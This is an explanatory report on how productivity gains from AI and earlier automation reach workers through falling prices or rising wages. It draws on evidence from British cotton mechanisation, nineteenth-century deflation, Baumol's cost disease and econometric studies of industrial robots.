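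The next table compares two workers in an economy where productivity, and with it the average real wage, grows by 3% a year. The second worker is in a trade that AI has made less valuable, where the real wage employers are willing to pay falls by 2% a year.

| | If prices rise 2% a year | If prices fall 3% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average worker | pay rises 5% | pay stays the same |
| Worker in the declining trade | pay stays the same | pay falls 5% |

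With 2% inflation, an employer in a declining trade can freeze pay for five years and lower the real wage by about 9% without a nominal cut. Anyone who looks only for cuts in dollar pay could therefore miss most of the damage if AI is making work less valuable. Comparing pay with prices, and with pay in other trades, would show more of it. But if the value of the work falls by 10% a year, 2% inflation is too low for a pay freeze to keep up, and jobs are at risk again.

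Central banks also have to judge when the productivity gains will arrive. Alberto Musalem, who heads the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, explains in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change…* (2026) that a short-lived rise in productivity growth tends to lower inflation, because costs fall. A lasting rise can have the opposite effect. Households expect higher incomes and firms expect higher profits, so both spend more straight away, and the central bank may have to raise interest rates. Musalem said in May 2026 that the AI boom was already creating demand for data centres, electricity and memory chips. His staff put the chance that the United States had entered a period of high productivity growth at only 25%.

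The St. Louis Fed's *Can AI Optimism Raise Inflation?* (2026) simulates an economy in which people learn that productivity will be much higher in a year. They immediately spend more, and inflation rises before firms can increase production. If the productivity gains arrive, inflation falls back towards 2% and the central bank can cut interest rates. If they don't, growth is weak and inflation stays high. If the central bank never raises interest rates, inflation stays high even when the gains arrive. Workers whose pay lags behind prices could therefore become poorer early in a successful AI boom.

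### The choice between falling prices and rising pay

The economist George Selgin argued in *Less Than Zero* (1997) that central banks should let prices fall when productivity rises, partly because fewer prices and wages then have to change. If computers become cheaper to make, their price can fall while other prices and wages stay the same. Keeping the general price level steady requires all other prices and wages to rise instead, and firms change many of those slowly. Selgin also argued that the low interest rates needed to stop prices falling in a boom can feed speculation, as he thought they had in the 1920s.

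Falling prices would also benefit workers who can't win a pay rise. In the first row of the table, the average worker gains 3% a year in both columns. With 2% inflation, that worker has to win a 5% pay rise every year. With falling prices, the worker gets the same gain if pay stays the same, and employers rarely cut pay. People with little bargaining power and pensioners on a fixed income would benefit most.

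Selgin's argument applies only to price falls caused by rising productivity, and he agreed that deflation caused by a collapse in spending is harmful. The long deflation of 1873 to 1896 is the usual test of whether productivity-driven deflation is harmless in practice.

The case against concerns the second row of the table. With prices falling by 3% a year, employers in the declining trade would have to cut pay by about 5% every year to keep everyone on. Most would avoid the cuts and employ fewer people. If AI changed the value of many jobs at once, many trades would be in this position, so the economy would need a way for real wages to fall without cuts in nominal pay. Even if employers did make the cuts, workers with mortgages would be in trouble. A fixed payment of $1,000 a month takes 25% of monthly pay of $4,000, but 32% after five cuts of 5%.

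Falling prices also leave a central bank with less room to fight a recession. It can't push interest rates much below zero, because people would hold cash instead of keeping money in the bank. When prices rise by 2% a year, a zero interest rate means borrowers repay 2% less in real terms than they borrowed. When prices fall by 3%, they repay 3% more, which discourages borrowing just when the economy needs more spending.

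A central bank that wanted prices to fall in line with productivity might also misjudge productivity. According to Musalem, American policymakers overestimated productivity growth in the 1970s, which helped inflation take hold. Selgin proposed aiming for steady growth in total spending and letting productivity determine how far prices fell, so that nobody would have to estimate productivity in advance.

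When information technology was raising productivity in the 1990s, the Federal Reserve kept its interest rate above 5% and let underlying inflation drift down from around 3% towards 2%. Workers got part of the gain through slower price rises. Because prices were still rising, employers in declining trades could lower real wages by freezing pay instead of cutting it.

In the long run, the choice of inflation target makes little difference to the average real wage, which depends on how much workers produce and what share of it they receive. It has more effect on who gains and who loses along the way. Falling prices favour people with secure jobs, savings or pensions. A 2% target favours people with debts and people whose trades are losing value, because it gives them a better chance of keeping their jobs at a lower real wage. The argument for the 2% target is stronger if AI disrupts many occupations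 within a few years.

### Faster pricing with AI

Changing a price takes work. Somebody has to collect information, decide on the new price and update it everywhere. Lenzu expects AI to make all this cheaper, so that firms change prices more often and respond more closely to their costs. The strength of the link between costs and inflation is

λ = [(1 − θ) / θ] × (1 − βθ) × (1 − Ω) × Θ

where θ is the share of firms that leave their prices alone in a given period, β the weight they give to future profits, and Ω how much each firm's price follows its rivals' prices instead of its own costs. Θ is lower when firms' costs move together, because each then has less reason to change its price relative to the others.

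If AI reduces the share of firms that leave their prices unchanged each quarter from three-quarters to half, λ becomes almost six times as large, with β at 0.99 and the other terms unchanged. But pricing software also makes it easier for firms to watch competitors. If Ω also rises from 0.3 to 0.6, λ becomes only a little over three times as large. Lenzu also cites research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices above the competitive level without communicating with one another. Such software could change prices every day and still pass on little of a cost saving.

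Productivity figures may also overstate the savings that firms can pass on. Lenzu points to early evidence that firms use AI mostly in marketing, customer support and other work that brings in revenue, and less in production. A firm that sells more, or charges more, because of AI looks more productive in the usual statistics even if its costs haven't changed.

Faster pricing would help workers only while costs were falling. When energy or chips became more expensive, the same software would raise prices sooner, and most people would still wait more than a year for their next pay rise. In the five-year example, if competing firms made the whole 14% price cut in the first year, workers would get their 16% gain at once. But the employer would start losing money on the unchanged worker in the first year instead of the fifth, leaving four fewer years for training, a move to another job or an increase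 in output.

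## Price and wage records from earlier waves of mechanisation

In the five-year example, workers gained because prices fell while their pay stayed the same. Britain and the United States came close to this between 1873 and 1896. When Britain mechanised cotton production a century earlier, yarn and cloth became several times cheaper, but most workers waited decades for a clear rise in what their pay could buy, and handloom weavers lost most of their income. In the twentieth century, light and computing became almost free while teaching and nursing became more expensive, but teachers and nurses could still buy more than before.

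### Cotton prices and the handloom weavers

To make cotton cloth, spinners twist raw cotton into yarn and weavers turn the yarn into cloth. Machines took over spinning first. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) reports that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s, 2,000 hours with the first spinning mules around 1780, and 300 hours by about 1795.

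Harley's *Prices and Profits in Cotton Textiles During the Industrial Revolution* gives yarn and cloth prices collected from cotton firms' account books. The table shows them alongside weavers' pay and average real earnings, which come mostly from *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020). Harley adjusted the prices for the cost of living, so a fall from 100 to 50 means that yarn halved in price relative to the cost of living. Weavers' pay is not adjusted.

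| Period | Price of medium yarn | Price of printing cloth | Handloom weaver's weekly pay | Average real earnings, all manual workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1770 | no figure | no figure | 75 pence | 100 |
| Early 1780s | 100 | 100 | no figure | 105 |
| 1800–05 | 33 | 48 | 276 pence (1805) | 109 |
| 1815–20 | 18 | 34 | 99 pence (1820) | 112 |
| 1825–30 | 12 | 20 | 75 pence (1830) | 114 |

Competition made firms pass their savings on to buyers. Richard Arkwright, who patented a spinning machine in 1769, made large profits for more than a decade. After his patent protection ended in the early 1780s, rivals expanded and prices dropped. Harley studied the accounts of three firms and found no sign of unusually high profits from then on. All three were successful, so their profits were probably higher than was typical for the industry, which strengthens his case.

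At first, cheap yarn made weavers prosperous. No machine could yet weave well, so more yarn meant more work for handloom weavers. The weaver's pay and the merchant's profit came out of the difference between the price of a piece of cloth and the price of the yarn in it. Adjusted for inflation, this difference grew from about 6 shillings in the early 1780s to almost 11 in the late 1790s. Many economists of the time concluded that machines would always create as much work as they destroyed. David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour, but two years later he added a chapter to his main book explaining that he had changed his mind.

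By then weavers' pay had fallen by almost two-thirds from its peak. The power loom, which wove by machine, arrived too late to explain most of this fall. Britain had about 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, when 240,000 people still wove by hand. In the first decade of the century a power loom was hardly faster than a handloom. Harley attributes the early fall to newcomers to the trade and to the Napoleonic Wars, which closed export markets. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little equipment, so high pay attracted people from other trades. There had been only 37,000 handloom weavers in 1780.

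Machines contributed more to the fall in handloom weavers' wages in the 1820s. By the middle of that decade, a power loom could work up to seven and a half times as fast as a handloom, and by 1833 Britain had at least 100,000 power looms. The dates suggest that war and overcrowding in the trade had already removed much of the weavers' wage premium before automation removed the rest, although Acemoglu and Johnson present the whole collapse as a case of automation.

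The number of handloom weavers remained at about 240,000 until 1831, 26 years after their pay had peaked, and then fell to 40,000 by 1850. Some stayed because they disliked factory discipline, but most had few alternatives. In 1820 factories employed only 11,000 people in weaving, and their owners preferred to hire women and children, who cost less than adult men. Many handloom weavers worked longer hours instead. By common accounts they worked four days a week in the good years, and up to 16 hours a day for six days a week by the 1830s. Their pay per hour therefore fell even more than the table shows.

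A parliamentary committee calculated in 1835 that a weaver's weekly pay bought 281 pounds of food around 1800 and 103 pounds around 1820, averaged over flour, oatmeal, potatoes and meat. The weavers who gave evidence were asking for help and had reason to exaggerate, but witnesses with no sympathy for them described the same decline. Combining the pay figures with Harley's prices suggests that weavers' pay also fell faster than the price of cloth, so that a week's weaving bought roughly a quarter less cloth in 1830 than in 1805. In Jones's example, by contrast, the shoemaker's hourly pay fell only as fast as the price of shoes.

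Hand spinners never had a boom. Schneider's *Technological Unemployment in the British Industrial Revolution* (2024) estimates that hand spinning employed up to 8% of the population around 1770. Most spinners were women working at home, and the occupation disappeared in little more than 50 years. Schneider's evidence contradicts, for many women, the older view, repeated by Acemoglu and Johnson, that growing trade soon absorbed displaced spinners. His *A historical episode of job destroying technology* discusses a survey of 1,563 parishes, of which 34% reported little or irregular work for women and 14% reported none. Weaving did employ some former spinners, but many of the new jobs went to other people or appeared in other places.

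Cheap yarn led to about 20 years of rising pay for weavers, followed by at least 25 years of falling pay. AI could have a similar effect on people whose work becomes more valuable when AI makes another step cheaper, such as those who check its output. Rising pay would not show that such a job was safe, because if the work is easy to learn, newcomers could push pay back down before AI could do it.

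### Engels' pause

Weavers were a minority, and other workers could have gained from cheap cloth. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, argues that for decades they gained very little. He named this period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the poverty of English factory towns in the 1840s. Allen reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage rose by 12%. Over the next 60 years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%.

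Crafts rechecked the first pair of figures. Allen's method gives a 39% rise in output per worker, and newer data give almost the same result. The 12% rise in real wages comes from a wage index by the historian Charles Feinstein. With Allen's own estimates of the cost of living, the rise is 18%. The gap between growth in output per worker and growth in wages therefore shrinks from 34 percentage points to 21. The table compares the two accounts by period.

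| Growth per year | Output per worker (Allen) | Real wage (Allen) | Output per worker (Crafts) | Real wage (Crafts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 1800 (Allen from 1760, Crafts from 1770) | 0.26% | 0.39% | 0.43% | 0.30% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% | 0.31% | 0.15% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% | 0.92% | 1.01% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% | not covered | not covered |

Both accounts show that wages hardly grew between 1800 and 1830. In Crafts's figures, average real earnings rose by less than 5% in the 40 years after 1790. Yarn was already much cheaper by the 1790s, but the average worker waited about 40 years for steady wage gains.

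Other historians find much larger gains. The economic historian Gregory Clark estimates that real wages rose 46.5% between 1780 and 1840, which would mean that wages kept up with output. All the main series show stagnant real wages up to 1815. Clark and Feinstein also largely agree about money wages, but they disagree about prices after 1815, above all the price of bread. Clark estimated bread prices from wheat prices because he suspected that bakers had lowered the quality of their loaves. Allen used the recorded price of a standard loaf of legally defined quality. Acemoglu and Johnson side with Allen because Clark has no direct evidence that the bread got worse. Bread and flour made up over a quarter of a working family's spending, so the choice of bread prices greatly affects the result. Allen adds that even Clark's series shows a pause, though a milder one.

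Most older series multiply a day's pay by a guess at the number of days people worked. *Unreal wages?* (Humphries and Weisdorf, 2019) avoids this guess by using the pay of people with yearly contracts, and according to Crafts its series rises by 35% over the same 60 years. The higher incomes in their series partly reflect what they call an "Industrious Revolution", in which people worked more. If a family earns 20% more by working 20% more days, an hour of its work buys no more than before.

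### Why cheap cloth did so little for the average worker

Cotton goods became cheap very quickly, but the workers who made them spent most of their pay on things whose prices did not fall as fast. In Allen's basket, clothing makes up 8% of a working family's spending, rent 11%, and food and drink almost three-quarters. If clothing had halved in price and nothing else had changed, the basket would have become only 4% cheaper. Even free clothing would have raised the real wage by less than 9%.

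Much of the gain also went abroad. Cotton made up 42% of British exports by value in 1814–16, and between 1801 and 1840 British exports became about 44% cheaper relative to imports. Suppose output per worker in a mill doubles, the price of its product halves and pay stays the same. The workers' pay is still the same share of the mill's revenue and buys twice as much of the product, but they buy little of it, so their standard of living barely changes. Nearly all of the gain goes to customers, many of them in other countries.

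Allen finds that labour's share of national income fell from about 56% in 1800 to 44% in 1860, while Crafts finds that it rose to 60%. They disagree because they adjusted pay for different prices. Allen compared output with pay adjusted for consumer prices. Labour's share should be calculated using the price of what the economy produces, and Crafts had newer data that let him do this, so his estimate is more convincing on this point. It also means that the slow growth of real wages is poor evidence that factory owners took the workers' share. Profits did grow, from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but in Crafts's figures almost all of that gain came out of landowners' share.

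Factors unrelated to machines also held wages back. War and bad harvests made food expensive at the start of the nineteenth century, and the Corn Laws, which restricted grain imports, kept it expensive until 1846. Annual population growth rose from about 0.4% before 1770 to 1.1% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts estimates that in earlier centuries such an increase would have cut real wages by about a quarter. By that standard, the 12% rise by 1820 was a good result.

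Allen gives more weight to a shortage of capital. The new industries needed machines, and their workers needed housing and towns. Firms could not easily use more labour in place of capital, so the return on capital rose from about 10% to over 20%. Business owners saved roughly a fifth of their profits, while workers on average saved nothing. Rising profits paid for more investment, which grew from 6% of output in 1760 to 11% in the 1830s. By the middle of the nineteenth century enough capital had accumulated to end the shortage, and wages began to grow with output. This resembles the model of Moll and colleagues, in which automation raises the return on wealth and delays or prevents a rise in pay.

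When Allen removed faster technical progress from his model, the economy did not grow and inequality did not rise. Removing population growth eliminated the pause in wages. But population grew just as fast after 1860, when wages were rising strongly, so population growth cannot be the whole explanation. The model's main weakness is that Allen built it to reproduce a fall in the labour share that Crafts's data do not show. The return on capital may well have risen, but probably by less than Allen estimates.

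New technology was also slow to raise productivity. James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but it had its greatest effect on British productivity about a century later. Even in 1851, textiles, metals and machine-making employed only 13% of workers. ITIF's *Misunderstanding the British Industrial Revolution Is Reinforcing Technology Pessimism About AI* (2025), from a think tank that favours new technology, argues that there was too little new output for either workers or owners to capture. Crafts's figures support that argument. ITIF also argues that people should distrust the idea because of Engels's politics, but that argument has no bearing on the wage data.

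The pause in British real wage growth is a weak precedent for predicting how long workers will wait for gains from AI. Based on the experience with computers and the internet, IMF (2025) expects AI to affect productivity sooner than earlier technologies of similar breadth did. AI may also lower the prices of a larger share of what workers buy than cotton machinery could. Institutions have changed too. The Financial Times' *Why are we still arguing about the industrial revolution?* points out that British workers then had no legal trade unions, no modern welfare state and, for the most part, no vote. The pause is more useful for showing how real wages depend on what people buy. If AI mainly lowers the prices of things that workers spend little on, rapid progress could again leave the average real wage almost unchanged.

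### The long deflation of 1873 to 1896

The general level of prices fell in the late nineteenth century. American consumer prices dropped by about 30% between 1873 and 1896, or about 1.5% a year, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's long-run index. *Good versus Bad Deflation* (Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish, 2004) describes falls of 1–3% a year in most countries, with the largest in the United States.

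Workers in both countries gained. By Allen's figures, real wages in Britain grew 1.61% a year between 1860 and 1900, faster than output per worker. The economist Clarence Long estimated in *Wages and Earnings in the United States, 1860–1890* (1960) that real pay in American manufacturing rose by about half between 1860 and 1890. Neither period exactly matches the period of deflation. But if real wages grow 1.6% a year while prices fall 1–2%, money wages hardly change. Most of the gain must therefore have come through cheaper goods, so workers did not have to wait for it.

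Food became cheap too, as railways and steamships brought American grain to Europe. Food took up most of a British worker's budget, so this was worth far more to the worker than cheap cloth had been. Allen doubts that cheap grain was decisive, because his model reproduces most of the rise in wages without it. But the model leaves out foreign trade and fits the years after 1860 less well than the years before, so it cannot show how much cheap grain contributed.

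Falling prices hurt people who sold the goods that had become cheap, and people who owed money. British farmers and landowners suffered from the grain imports. American farmers believed that their crop prices had fallen faster than the prices of the manufactured goods they bought, according to *Good versus Bad Deflation* (2004), the NBER's summary of the study by Bordo and colleagues. Few people had expected the deflation, so farmers who had borrowed to buy land had to sell more wheat than planned to repay their loans.

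Economists disagree about how much of the deflation was due to productivity. The United States, Britain and Germany were on the gold standard, which meant anyone could exchange their money for a fixed weight of gold. The supply of money therefore depended on the supply of gold. World gold production hardly grew between 1870 and 1890, while the output of goods grew quickly. Gold production increased after discoveries in South Africa and elsewhere, and prices rose again from the mid-1890s.

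Bordo and colleagues tried to separate the causes of the deflation statistically, using prices, output and the money supply in the three countries from 1880 to 1913. They sorted unexpected changes into three kinds: changes in supply, such as better technology, which could permanently affect output; changes in the money supply, which could permanently affect both output and prices; and other changes in demand, which could affect neither for long. They found that better supply and scarce money both contributed to the deflation. They called it "primarily good" because scarce money explained much of the fall in prices but little of the change in output.

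The study's method assumes that a change in supply cannot lower prices permanently, so it is unlikely to attribute a long deflation to productivity. The assumption holds when one country becomes more productive and its prices fall, because it then exports more, gold flows in, and the larger money supply pushes prices back up. But if all countries on the gold standard become more productive together, they cannot all draw gold from one another, and prices stay lower. The study would attribute those lower prices to a shortage of money. Its estimates of how much money and productivity each contributed to deflation are therefore less reliable than its finding that falling prices did little harm to output.

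Other work by members of the same group is more cautious. Bordo and Redish, in *Is Deflation depressing?*, compared the United States with Canada and concluded that a simple division into good and bad deflation does not fit the period. Changes in the money supply affected output more in Canada than in the United States. *Deflation, Productivity Shocks and Gold* finds both good and bad deflation in the United States. There were also severe recessions, especially in the early 1890s, that do not show up in growth rates averaged over two decades.

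The deflation of the 1930s was much faster and had a different cause. American consumer prices fell by about a quarter from 1929 to 1933 because spending had collapsed. By 1933 about a quarter of American workers had no job, so cheaper goods were little help to them.

Bordo and colleagues suggest that scarce money did little harm before 1914 because it lowered prices instead of output. This required firms to adjust wages and prices fairly readily. Modern payroll records show that employers now rarely cut pay, so the same shortage of money might put more people out of work today. The period is good evidence that workers can gain from slowly falling prices while productivity is rising in many industries. It is much less reassuring about a technology that lowers the value of many jobs within a few years.

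### The price of light and computing in hours of work

In *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996), the economist William Nordhaus compared the price of light across centuries without having to choose a price index. He calculated how long an ordinary worker had to work to buy 1,000 lumen-hours of light, which an old 60-watt bulb gives in about an hour and a quarter. Buying that much light took 5.4 hours of work in 1800, with candles, and less than half a second in 1992, with a compact fluorescent bulb.

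A price in hours of work combines the two changes that this whole question is about:

hours of work needed = price in money / hourly pay

The money price of light fell from about 40 cents to about an eighth of a cent, a factor of more than 300. Hourly pay rose about 140-fold, partly because of inflation. Together, these changes meant that an hour's work bought about 45,000 times as much light. Light became cheap mainly through technology, but higher pay also helped workers afford it.

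Ordinary price indices missed most of the fall in the price of light because they compared the prices of candles, lamp oil and electricity, not how much light a buyer got for the money. Nordhaus estimated that they overstated the rise in the price of light by a factor of 900 to 1,600. The same could happen with AI if statisticians record that a subscription still costs $20 a month but don't adjust for improvements in the software. Official real wages would then understate what workers have gained.

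Nordhaus found an even larger change in computing. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), he estimated that computers had become between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times better than calculation by hand, depending on the measure, with most of the progress after the Second World War. The job of human "computer", which involved doing sums for astronomers, engineers and insurers, disappeared.

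Such numbers are a poor guide to the whole real wage, because most households spend only a small part of their budgets on light and computing. People also gain from using more light than they could once afford, and from new products that cheap light or computing makes possible, but those gains do not help them pay rent.

### Baumol's account of expensive services

While goods became cheaper, many services became more expensive. William Baumol and William Bowen explained why in *Performing Arts: The Economic Dilemma* (1966). A string quartet takes as many musicians and minutes to play as it did when it was composed. But musicians' pay has risen, because an orchestra that still paid the wages of 1800 would lose its players to other jobs. With pay rising and output per hour unchanged, each performance costs more. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

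The mechanism needs only two trades and one wage. If an hour of work makes a goods or b lessons, and people can move freely between the two trades, then

price of a good = w / a  
price of a lesson = w / b  
price of a lesson relative to a good = a / b

where w is the hourly wage. When a grows and b does not, lessons become dearer relative to goods at exactly the rate at which factories become more productive. Suppose that this rate is 2% a year for 50 years, that teaching does not change and that the price of goods in money stays the same.

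| | At the start | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Goods made in an hour | 1 | 2.7 |
| Lessons taught in an hour | 1 | 1 |
| Hourly pay in both trades | $10 | $27 |
| Price of a good | $10 | $10 |
| Price of a lesson | $10 | $27 |
| What an hour's pay buys, if the basket is one good and one lesson | half a basket | 0.73 of a basket |

Everyone's real wage rises by 46%, including the teachers', although they teach no faster than before. An hour's pay buys 2.7 times as many goods as at the start and the same number of lessons. The higher price of lessons reflects the teachers' higher pay and does not mean that people have become poorer. It does limit the rise in real wages, which would have been 169% if the basket consisted only of goods.

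In *Baumol's Diseases* (2008), Nordhaus tested the argument on data from American industries for 1948 to 2001. Relative prices clearly rose in industries with slow productivity growth, as Baumol predicted. Productivity is hard to measure in education and healthcare, where a smaller class or a better treatment may look like waste. Some of the apparent cost disease may therefore reflect better quality, and some may come from causes outside the theory, such as limits on who can practise medicine.

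In Baumol's account, workers gain without waiting decades, because employers compete for staff and so pay in services follows pay elsewhere. People who depend on services lose if their incomes don't keep up, such as a pensioner on a fixed income who needs a carer. Governments that pay for schools and hospitals also face higher costs every year, even if nobody has become less efficient.

Teachers' pay rose because factories still needed workers and would have hired teachers away if schools had paid too little. AI could remove that alternative by letting factories make goods with almost no labour. Displaced workers may then look for jobs in teaching and care and push down pay there, as newcomers did in handloom weaving.

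## Statistical studies of robots, computers and productivity booms

Machines, war, bad harvests and population growth all affected British pay at the same time, and historians still disagree about how much each contributed. Economists who study industrial robots and computers try to isolate the effect of machines by comparing places, industries or firms that automated more with others that automated less. Most find that robots lower the pay of workers who compete with them, relative to other workers. There is less evidence on prices, and these comparisons can't easily show whether the average worker can buy more.

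### Robots and pay in American local economies

*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared 722 American commuting zones, areas where most people both live and work. It counted as robots only machines that need no operator and that firms can reprogram for several manual tasks, such as welding and packing. American firms added about one such robot per thousand workers between 1993 and 2007. Carmakers used 38% of all robots.

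The data counted robots by industry and country, not by town, so the two economists estimated each area's exposure from its mix of industries. If carmakers employ 10% of an area's workers and add 20 robots per thousand workers, the area's exposure rises by two robots per thousand workers.

Firms sometimes buy robots for reasons that also affect pay, such as pressure from a union. To separate the effect of robots on pay from the effect of those reasons, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted American robot use from robot use in the same industries in Denmark, Finland, France, Italy and Sweden, which were ahead of the United States in robotics. A Swedish carmaker has no reason to install robots because of a union dispute in Detroit, so growth in robot use that both countries share more likely reflects better technology.

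"Robots and Jobs: Evidence from US Labor Markets" (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered hourly pay in an area by 0.77% and the share of people in work by 0.39 percentage points, compared with an area that gained no robots. That is about six jobs per robot, including jobs in shops, construction and personal services that lost local customers. Pay fell mainly in the bottom third of the wage distribution, but among people without a college degree the losses extended much further up the distribution. Even people with a master's degree or doctorate did not gain.

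Pay and employment in the exposed areas followed a similar path to those elsewhere between 1970 and 1990, which makes it less likely that these areas were already in long decline. The method would still give misleading estimates if something else affected the same industries in both the United States and Europe. The obvious candidate is competition from Chinese imports, which reduced employment about two and a half times as much as robots did. The estimates for robots barely change when Acemoglu and Restrepo account for those imports.

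"Robots and Jobs" by Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the US, but it found no similar harm from investment in computers or from capital investment in general. The paper attributes the difference to the displacement effect, because robots took over workers' tasks and most other equipment did not. Whether AI is more like robots or other equipment will depend on the job.

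Pay also seems to have adjusted slowly. Over the longer period from 1990 to 2014, the estimated effect of a robot on wages was over 40% larger, while the effect on employment was about a third smaller. Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that some jobs returned as wages continued to fall. This fits the payroll evidence that employers avoid pay cuts and reduce hiring first. However, the longer period also includes the deep recession after the 2008 financial crisis.

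### From local losses to national purchasing power

If robots make cars cheaper, people everywhere can buy cheaper cars, whether or not a factory near them has robots. A comparison between areas misses this gain. In simplified form, the comparison is

change in pay in an area = α + β × robots added per thousand workers + other local influences

where β is the −0.77% and α is whatever affects all areas equally. The same reasoning applies to what pay can buy. The table shows two imaginary countries with the same β, for an area that adds one robot per thousand workers and an area that adds none.

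| Nationwide gain from cheaper goods | Real wage in the area with robots | Real wage in the area without robots | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | −0.57% | +0.2% | −0.77% |
| 1% | +0.23% | +1% | −0.77% |

Workers in the exposed area become poorer in one country and richer in the other, but a researcher comparing the two areas would get the same estimate in both countries.

To estimate national effects from local ones, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model in which areas trade with one another and households across the country share the profits from robots. They assumed that a robot does the work of three people and cuts the cost of a task by 30%, and that three-quarters of spending goes to local services. They then set how strongly people's willingness to work responds to pay, and how steeply the cost of robots rises with demand, so that the model reproduced the local results. In this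 model, one more robot per thousand workers lowers the national average wage by 0.42% and national employment by 3.3 jobs per robot.

These national figures are less certain than the local ones, as the two economists acknowledge. Reasonable changes to the assumed numbers make little difference, but every version relies on the same model of how areas affect one another.

The 0.42% also overstates the loss of purchasing power in the model, because it measures pay against the price of traded goods such as cars. In the model, local services need only labour, so their price falls by the same 0.42% as pay. If these services make up three-quarters of what people buy, the whole basket gets about 0.3% cheaper and the real wage falls by only about 0.1%. Real services have other costs too, such as a hairdresser's rent, so the loss would probably be between 0.1% and 0.42%.

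Even a small fall seems to contradict Caselli and Manning's theorem that better technology raises the average wage, but the two models make different assumptions about capital. Caselli and Manning assume that firms can get as many machines as they want at a constant cost. In *Robots and Jobs*, the stock of other capital is fixed, and the local specialists who install and program robots charge more when demand rises. Much of the gain therefore goes to owners and robot suppliers. Income from capital and profits rises by 1.87%, while productivity in traded goods rises by only 0.33%. The theorem may still hold over a longer period, once firms have more capital and there are more installers.

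*Automation and Rent Dissipation*, a later study of wage premiums by the same two economists, covered software and other machinery as well as robots. It found that automation raised average real wages by less than 2% over 36 years. Its estimates and those for robots are small, and whether they are positive or negative depends on assumptions about who receives the gains. They give little support to the idea that automation before 2022 made the average American worker much richer or much poorer.

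### Which workers lost

Averages hide large differences between groups. In a 2022 study, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that automation accounted for 50–70% of the changes since 1980 in the American wage structure, the pattern of pay differences between groups such as men without a high-school diploma and women with a degree. They used much the same method as in their study of wage premiums and found that pay fell behind in the groups most exposed to automation.

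The 50–70% estimate describes relative pay. If one group's real wage rises by 30% and another's by 10%, automation could explain most of the gap even though both groups can buy more. The estimate is therefore strong evidence that automation increased inequality, but it can't show whether prices fell further than pay.

In Germany, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) found that workers who already had jobs fared better. They used administrative records of individual careers, which let them follow people as well as places. Factories that adopted robots tended to keep their existing staff and move them to new tasks. Robots still reduced manufacturing jobs, but growth in services made up for the loss. Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021) note in *Robots at Work?* that the harm fell mainly on young people entering the labour market. They also say that the German and American results both show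 robots reducing employment and wages in manufacturing.

The difference for existing staff may reflect Germany's stronger unions and employment protection, although a comparison of two countries can't establish the cause. A study of existing employees can also miss much of the damage to employment. If a factory keeps all 1,000 of its workers but stops hiring apprentices, its payroll records don't include the 18-year-olds it would have hired.

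### Robots, output prices and pay across industries

Few studies measure prices and pay together. Graetz and Michaels (2018) did so in *Robots at work*, for industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points to annual labour productivity growth, raising productivity by roughly 5% over the whole period. Robots also lowered the prices of what the industries produced and raised pay. Total employment did not fall significantly, but the share of work done by low-skilled people did.

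Like the American study, this one had to separate the effect of robots from the reasons firms bought them. To do this, it used the share of each industry's working hours that had gone to tasks robots could do. An industry with many welders had more use for robots than one with many teachers, whatever was happening to its prices or wages.

The results resemble the optimistic case, with cheaper goods and higher pay, but they depend heavily on which industries are included. Bekhtiar and colleagues reran the comparison with the original code, first for all industries and then only for manufacturing and mining, which had nearly all the robots. Makers of cars and other transport equipment had added about eight robots per million hours worked, while education and research had added 0.06 and construction 0.02.

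| Effect of more robots on | All industries | Manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | positive | positive, about half as large |
| Output prices | lower | no statistically significant effect |
| Hourly pay | higher | lower |

The original study ranked industries by growth in robot use and compared the ranks instead of the growth figures. This reduces the influence of errors and extreme values, but a difference of one rank counts the same between two industries with hardly any robots as between two with thousands. Some of the apparent effect of robots may therefore have been a difference between factories, which face competition from all over the world, and schools, which mostly serve one country and don't compete on price.

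The reversal for pay also depends on adjusting for workers' ages and for changes in the share of women. Firms whose staff are ageing may buy more robots because middle-aged workers are scarce and expensive. If age is left out of the analysis, the high pay that led to the purchase can look like an effect of the robots. This is a good reason to prefer the negative estimate for pay. The result for prices is harder to interpret because the comparison covers fewer industries, so a modest fall in prices could be real but too small to detect.

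French evidence supports the view that firms pass some of the gains from automation on to customers. Philippe Aghion and colleagues used plant and firm records to study manufacturing from 1994 to 2015. In their 2020 working paper, a 10% increase in automation lowered a firm's prices by about 0.5% and raised its sales by 3.7%, its employment by 2.8% and its profits by 7.8%. Because profits are only part of revenue, a 7.8% rise in profits can be similar in value to a 0.5% price cut. If profits started at 10% of sales, they would rise to about 10.4%, so owners would keep an extra 0.4% of revenue while customers paid 0.5% less.

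These French firms hired people while American areas with more robots lost jobs. The results differ partly because a firm that lowers its prices can take customers from its rivals, which then cut jobs. A study of individual firms can miss those losses while counting the new jobs. Aghion and colleagues also looked at whole industries and found that automation raised employment only where firms faced international competition, which suggests that some of the lost jobs were abroad.

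### Productivity booms and producer prices

The St. Louis Fed's *Do Productivity Booms Push Down Prices?* (2026) reports that American industries with unusually strong productivity growth, which sometimes coincided with new technologies, had relative declines in producer price inflation. Producer prices are what firms receive for their output, before wholesalers and shops add their costs. Prices in these industries may still have risen, but more slowly than prices elsewhere.

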